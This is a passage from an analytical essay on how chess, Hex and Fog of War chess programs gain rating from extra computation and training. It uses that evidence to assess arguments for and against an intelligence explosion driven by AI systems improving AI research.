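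This took about 700 million games, which were feasible because the networks were small and the whole program ran on graphics cards. Training took about 500 hours on these cards, and playing the games took another 100. Jones then set MoHex's rating at zero. His best programs split 128 games evenly with MoHex, so their play was close to perfect.

Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as training continued. It started at the level of random play, rose, and levelled off at some limit. For each amount of computing power, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. He called the resulting curve the compute frontier, and fitted its rising part with

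rating = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·b − 4400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and b the width of the board. The rating can't go above zero, which is perfect play, or below the level of random play. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of −620 and 10¹⁶ give −110. The line reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

In Hex, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 500 Elo on every board size. Each step up in board width multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Larger boards therefore delay the point where gains level off, as they do in Go, but in Hex they don't change the gain per doubling before that point.

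The rating of random play also drops as boards get larger. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points with each step up in board size, but his fitted constants give 270. The smaller figure agrees better with the gap of about 2,000 points he reports for 9×9.

### What the frontier separates

An individual network usually stopped improving because it had reached its own limit. The frontier tracks the best network available at each amount of computing power, so no single network's limit holds it back. It kept rising until it reached perfect play. This is the clearest evidence in any of these games that steady improvement can end solely because play has become perfect.

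The frontiers support a roughly constant gain in the middle of the range, but they can't show how soon the gains start to shrink near the top. Jones's formula uses a straight line that stops abruptly at the ceiling of zero. He also tried an S-shaped curve, in which the gains shrink gradually, and it fitted the data equally well. He preferred the straight line because its constants are easier to interpret.

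The exact slope also depends on the opponents, because rating differences need not add up as Elo assumes. Jones checked this by rating every version against a single strong program instead of the whole pool. The curves had the same form, but the slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in computing power.

Jones summarizes the slope as a rule that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games. That corresponds to 120 Elo per doubling, but 500 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power is 150 per doubling, or a score of 70%.

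Jones compares the rule with a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 and the other 200, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two thirds of the time. A player with k times its opponent's power leads by 400·log₁₀(k) Elo. This lead grows by the same amount each time k doubles, without limit, because a higher number is always possible. Hex differs from the model at the highest level of play, because a perfect move can't be improved. Jones regards the resemblance as a coincidence unless other games show it too.

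Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar steady gains from training in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes all of these curves as power laws. If a player's strength is defined so that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of winning, strength grows as a fixed power of the amount of computation. Jones's slope gives an exponent of about 1.25, and the toy model gives exactly 1.

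### Training in place of search

Jones's main curves measure the effect of training, and every program in those games searched 64 nodes per move, so the curves can't be compared directly with the gain from doubling an engine's thinking time. In a separate test on the 9×9 board, he varied the search of trained networks from 1 to 512 nodes.

Each network's rating again followed an S-shaped curve, so the gain from a doubling first grew and then shrank. Althoefer (2010) had already noticed small gains at low amounts of search in programs that choose moves by random games alone. A program with too little search may gain less from a doubling than one with a moderate amount, and a series of doublings that starts with too little search can hide the later decline.

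*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted one of Jones's search curves, for a network with two layers of 128 neurons, and extrapolated it accurately. Training was the same at every point on this curve, so all of the change in strength came from search.

Jones compared networks at equal ratings and found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, down to a single node. Fifteen times the search is 3.9 doublings, so if ten times the training gains 500 Elo, each doubling of search in this range gains about 130. This is a rough average, since the curve for a single network is not straight.

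Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might occur. Training takes a lot of compute, but a program does it once and benefits in every game.

### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and players are not told when they are in check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player 16–4.

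Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has observed, usually up to a million. It samples at most a few hundred of them and builds a tree of possible continuations. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this tree, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. It then extends the tree and repeats the calculation until its time runs out. The equilibrium may require it to choose between moves at random, since a predictable player is easy to exploit.

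Zhang and Sandholm ran eight matches of 10,000 games in which one copy of a program had twice as much time as the other. The shares of decisive games and the Elo gains are calculated from their results.

| Seconds per move | Score with more time | Draws | Share of decisive games | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 9% | 57% | 45 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 12% | 57% | 45 |
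| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 15% | 58% | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 16% | 55% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 16% | 54% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 15% | 53% | 16 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 15% | 53% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16% | 53% | 16 |

The 95% margin of error on each gain is between 6 and 7 points, so the drop from 47 to 28 and the decline across the whole series are both real. The first three gains may be equal to each other, and the last three may be too. Draws can't explain the decline, because their share stayed near 15% from the third match on while the gain fell by two thirds.

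Even the largest of these gains is small compared with the 144 points that the chess engine Komodo gained from its first measured doubling. Luck may account for part of the gap, because it compresses ratings much as draws do. When a game depends on a guess about unseen pieces, the better player sometimes guesses wrong. If such guesses made 60% of games a coin toss, a copy that won 75% of the rest would score only 60% overall, and its lead would shrink from 191 Elo to 70.

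But with that much luck in the game, Obscuro could not have scored 85.1% against the best previous program. Even if it dropped points only in games decided by chance, with each side equally likely to win, those games made up no more than 30% of the match. If the share is similar when Obscuro plays a copy of itself, removing those games would raise the last gains only from about 16 rating points to 23.

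A more likely explanation for the small gains is that Obscuro analyses only a sample of the possible positions. If it samples 300 positions out of a million, the true position is almost certainly not among them, and the extra time is spent analysing positions that are not on the board. This still helps when the best move is the same in the sampled positions as in the real one, but not when it depends on a detail that none of the sampled positions contains.

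Obscuro's evaluation is also flawed because it scores the ends of its lines with Stockfish 14, which is designed for ordinary chess, where both players see the whole board. In Fog of War chess, a piece under attack may be safe if the opponent can't see it, and a strong-looking position may be worth little to a player who doesn't know where the enemy king is. Searching deeper moves these errors further into the future but doesn't remove them.

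Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version that replaced even this evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares. That is a lead of about 260 Elo, compared with about 240 gained from all eight doublings together. Zhang and Sandholm suggest training an evaluation specifically for games with hidden information, and choosing the sampled positions with a model of how the opponent plays instead of uniformly at random. If either change increased the gains from extra time, that would be direct evidence that the program, not the game, had limited them.

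For now, the Obscuro matches rule out draws as an explanation but can't separate the program's limits from a ceiling. Even a perfect player loses some games of Fog of War chess, so Obscuro's four losses to the top human don't show how far it is from perfection, and no perfect player exists to test it against. Hex is the only one of these games in which the experiment isolated the ceiling. It used MoHex to locate the ceiling and the frontier to remove the limits of individual networks. In checkers, the ceiling and draws act together. The Othello matches would separate the ceiling from draws if there were enough games to establish the decline.

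## What writers on AI infer from the flattening

Chess programs have needed exponentially more computation for a steady rise in rating, and most individual programs gain less from each further doubling. Some writers on AI infer that greater intelligence may soon stop helping in other fields too. They usually use this to argue against the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one.

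### If designing machines is like chess

In a January 2018 post on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed a graph on which chess programs' ratings rise in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Computers and algorithms improved exponentially over the same period. Felten asked what would follow if designing machines is like chess, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its skill at design.

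In that case, he suggested, intelligence I would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = log I

If a machine's design skill is the base-10 logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with 10 units of intelligence improves by 1 unit per year, and a machine with a million units improves by 6. If design skill were proportional to intelligence, the second would improve 100,000 times as fast as the first. Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but said that nobody can know for sure. He concluded only that people who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof.

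The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) draws a stronger conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He rejects the idea that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his five reasons is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which he expects many readers to find implausible. His main evidence is a study of chess, Go and three other fields, and he concludes from it that exponential increases in computing capacity bring at best linear improvements.

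Both writers' arguments need only a log-linear curve, in which each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of rating points. Both arguments would be stronger if the gain per doubling fell.

### Sixty years of programs on one line

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each could search per second. For Go, it used 104 data points from 1990 onwards. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go ratings.

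This differs from the gain in a self-play match. As in Newborn's 1978 comparison, the faster programs also had better software, so the gain estimated by a regression on computing power alone includes the gains from both. In the chess data, computing power grew by 38% a year, or tenfold in about seven years. Suppose that a tenfold increase by itself adds 100 points and that better software adds another 20 points a year. Hardware then contributes 14 of the 34 points gained each year, but the regression would show a gain of about 240 points per tenfold increase and attribute nearly all the progress to hardware.

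Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better performance, citing tests of its effect by experts in each field. The American weather service, for example, checks whether a forecast improves when the computer runs for longer. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it produced all of the correlation. The corresponding tests in chess are the time-doubling matches, in which Komodo's gain fell from 144 points to 51 over eight doublings.

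The historical line can stay straight even though each program's curve flattens, because each new generation starts on a higher curve. In Hex, Jones's frontier of the best available networks likewise rose steadily while individual networks levelled off. The engine data therefore support Felten's and Thorstad's premise for a fixed program given more hardware, and even suggest that it is too generous. They support it much less for a program that someone keeps improving, the case that matters for self-improving machines.

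### Old programs on new computers

Chess allows a direct test of how much the software contributed. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a comparison of an old engine and a new one. He wanted to separate the progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

His design has two parts. The first is to run the old engine on the hardware of its own time and find how little computation the new engine needs to match it. This measures how far software has improved at the old level of play. The second is to run the new engine on modern hardware and find how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. This result also includes adaptation to larger searches. He imagined that the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need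 10,000 times the new hardware.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke had Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 ± 63 Elo points behind. That implied a rating of 2689 for Rebel, compared with 2415 on a Pentium computer from 1994.

He also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13. A good desktop processor of 2021 was about eight times as fast as one of 2013, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions on equal hardware depends on who measured it, so the table has two rows for this comparison.

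| Comparison | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 (1994 computer) to Stockfish 13 (2020 computer) | 274 | 941 | 23% |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) to Stockfish 13 (2021), independent rating list | 189 | 379 | 33% |
| The same, by Stockfish's own tests | 189 | 631 | 23% |

Hippke gave hardware a share of 30% to 50% in the Stockfish comparison because he divided the gain from hardware by the software gap alone. For Rebel he divided it by the total progress, as the table does in every row. Most of the difference between the two shares disappears when both are calculated the same way, though Hippke thought it arose because hardware's share shrinks over longer periods.

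By his account, Rebel had about 200 times as much search on the modern computer, so it gained 36 points per doubling, half of what Thompson and colleagues found across programs. That multiple may be too high, because he states that Rebel searched 17.5 million positions per move, but at his settings it would have searched only about 3 million (2.1 seconds on a processor core that searched 1.5 million positions per second). Even with 3 million, Rebel gained at most about 53 points per doubling.

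Rebel's results also show why Christiano asked for two matches. Stockfish 13 was level with Rebel when it searched 20,000 positions per move and Rebel searched 16 million, a factor of 800. Hippke did not measure the other direction, in which Rebel gets extra search to close the 941-point gap. At 53 points per doubling, Rebel would need about 18 more doublings, or 200,000 times as much search, and at 36 points it would need 70 million times as much. These are rough extrapolations, and flattening would push them higher. The same improvement in software is therefore worth a factor of hundreds or of millions in search, depending on the level of play. Between Stockfish 3 and 13, the two directions gave nearly equal factors of about 27 and 32, although the first comes from only ten games.

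*Measuring hardware overhang* draws the opposite conclusion to Felten's from this kind of evidence. If programs use their computers badly, a better algorithm could make them much stronger without any new hardware. Hippke expected future chess algorithms to use 2020 hardware 100 to 1,000 times as efficiently. Stockfish has since made part of that gain, as version 14 needs about 6 to 16 times as much time as version 17 to match it.

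The overhang looks larger in hindsight than it was. Stockfish 8 can run on a 1990s computer, but programmers at the time could not have developed it on one because they could not have played enough test games. Christiano asked experimenters to exclude knowledge that came from large computers, such as endgame tables and learned evaluations, or at least to measure its effect, so that computing power used in development would not be mistaken for human ingenuity.

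### Elo and the odds of winning

Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo represents exponential progress. If we leave out draws, an Elo difference is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. A constant Elo gain per doubling therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. Ten times the computing power came with a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds by four.

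Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He called the exponential version of the scale "ExpElo" and agreed that it predicts exactly the same results. Any quantity that grows linearly on one scale grows exponentially on another, so the question is which scale is the natural measure of intelligence at a task. For chess he chose Elo, because officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation divides players into 200-point classes.

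Sami Liedes answered that players can only be ranked, so any numerical measure of their strength is arbitrary and nothing follows from its growth rate. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but pointed out that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

The choice of scale decides what Felten's equation predicts. If a machine's skill as a designer corresponds to the odds of winning instead of to Elo, the equation becomes

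dI/dt = Iᵖ

where p is the Elo gain from ten times the computation, divided by 400. With 242 points, p is about 0.6, and intelligence grows roughly as time to the power of 2.5. Ten times as long then brings over 300 times as much intelligence. At p = 1, growth is exponential, and above that it reaches infinity in a finite time. The dividing line is about 120 Elo per doubling. Komodo's first two doublings gained more than that and its later ones less, and training gained Jones's Hex networks about 150. The same kind of engine data can therefore yield almost linear growth or an explosion. Chess can't settle which scale is right for design, because a rating measures results against opponents and a designer has none.

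Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning at chess have, but they are a poor answer unless better odds correspond to something useful in designing machines. His argument is stronger in fields with natural units, where the logarithmic relationship doesn't come from the choice of scale. According to Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power reduces the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. But these data also mix the effects of better methods and bigger computers, and the trend line for protein folding is based on only five models, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold.

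The same disagreement has arisen about language models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a capability index, which rises in a shallow straight line, with the time horizon measured by the testing organization METR, which curves sharply upwards. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. The post suggests that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks, much as ExpElo is an exponential function of Elo.

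### A ceiling far above the best players

Felten also argued from chess that ratings would soon stop rising on either scale, because a player can't do better than perfect. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. It then makes about one mistake every two games. Even if it loses every game in which it errs, it draws the other half against a perfect player, for a score of at least 25%. Its rating is therefore at most about 200 points below the perfect player's.

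Felten, citing research by Ken Regan, estimated that a perfect player would be rated around 3600 and AlphaZero perhaps 3500, and he forecast that ratings would level off within a few years. His reasoning shows that there is a limit, but his estimate of it was less certain. Stockfish had reached about 3700 on one blitz list by 2020, though his forecast was more accurate for long games from ordinary openings.

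The limit on chess results lies far above the best human play, though that distance depends on the game, and a limit on chess results is not a limit on intelligence. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish 665 points above 2882, the highest rating any human has reached, so it would score about 98% against a player with that rating. After Stockfish 8 passed 2882 on Hippke's ladder, at least three more doublings each added more than 50 points. Nothing in the engine curves suggests that gains run out near human level.

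Chess programs nevertheless progressed slowly through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best humans, and another 11 to reach the best level of 2020. This supports Felten's expectation of gradual progress in chess. It is weak evidence about the returns to thinking time, because the pace also depended on how fast computers and programs improved.

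Steady gains in performance may not bring steady gains in usefulness. In the fourth post of his series on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten described a simple model in which better performance at a task adds much value only within a limited interval. Chess scores against a fixed opponent follow this pattern. Going from 200 rating points behind to 200 ahead raises the score from 24% to 76%, but going from 400 ahead to 800 ahead raises it only from 91% to 99%. Those extra 400 points would still matter against an opponent who was also improving. Felten also allowed that a better solution to one task may help with others. Chess matches can't test this, because a better chess move doesn't improve anything outside the game.

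### More thinking or more research

A self-play match measures how much the same program gains from thinking longer, whereas a machine that designs better machines is doing research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already warned against using one kind of return to infer the other. He treated the claim that exponential inputs yield linear gains as a position to test, and listed evidence on both sides.

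Yudkowsky cited chess as evidence both for and against diminishing returns. A fixed program gains a roughly constant amount of Elo each time its computing power is multiplied by a given factor. But Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using a fifth as many arithmetic operations per second. (The comparison favors Rybka, since Deep Blue did much of its work on 480 specialized chess processors.) He also noted that humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, which is only two doublings, and he thought they get far more than four times the practical benefit. He concluded that no single law governs the returns to intelligence, and he wanted a model of how chess programs improve with both computing power and engineering time.

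A feedback loop in AI research depends on how much software improves when the total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on their own software, and that doubling its efficiency lets twice as many of them run on the same computers. Each improvement will then arrive sooner than the last if doubling the total effort more than doubles efficiency, but progress will slow down if efficiency less than doubles.

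Thorstad argues separately that good ideas become harder to find. His main example is computer chips, where research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity still doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in that period. Sustaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. Yudkowsky cites the same industry as evidence of good returns, because computing power grew faster than Intel's investment. A loop can accelerate even as productivity falls in Thorstad's sense, as long as research is the only bottleneck. Thorstad doubts that it would be, since better hardware also requires factories, materials and energy.

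For chess, comparing versions of Stockfish shows how much efficiency improved but not how much research effort that took. Version 3 needs 32 times as much computation as version 13 to match it, so efficiency doubled five times in eight years. If total research effort grew eightfold, each doubling of effort brought 1.7 doublings of efficiency, and a feedback loop of AI improving AI would accelerate. If effort grew a hundredfold, each doubling brought only 0.75, and the loop would slow down. Christiano offered a smaller prize for an estimate of the total investment in chess engines, and in 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used Stockfish's records to try to estimate returns to research. Counting only programmers would be misleading, because the number of test games also grew.

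AlphaZero's training contains a small loop of self-improvement, because the network learns from its own search. That loop levelled off in Jones's Hex networks, but it only adjusted the weights of a fixed design, whereas a research system could change the design. *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticisms, is about loops in which AI systems do research. It defines the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

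Even an exact figure for chess might not apply to AI research in general. Someone replied to Christiano that chess is far from typical, because he had chosen it for its long and consistent record. Choosing on that basis favours slow, steady progress and leaves out problems on which one paper cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano agreed that improvements to neural networks differ from improvements to tree search, but still considered the two related. He would expect something similar for neural networks if doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, and would be more sceptical if such returns turned out to be rare.
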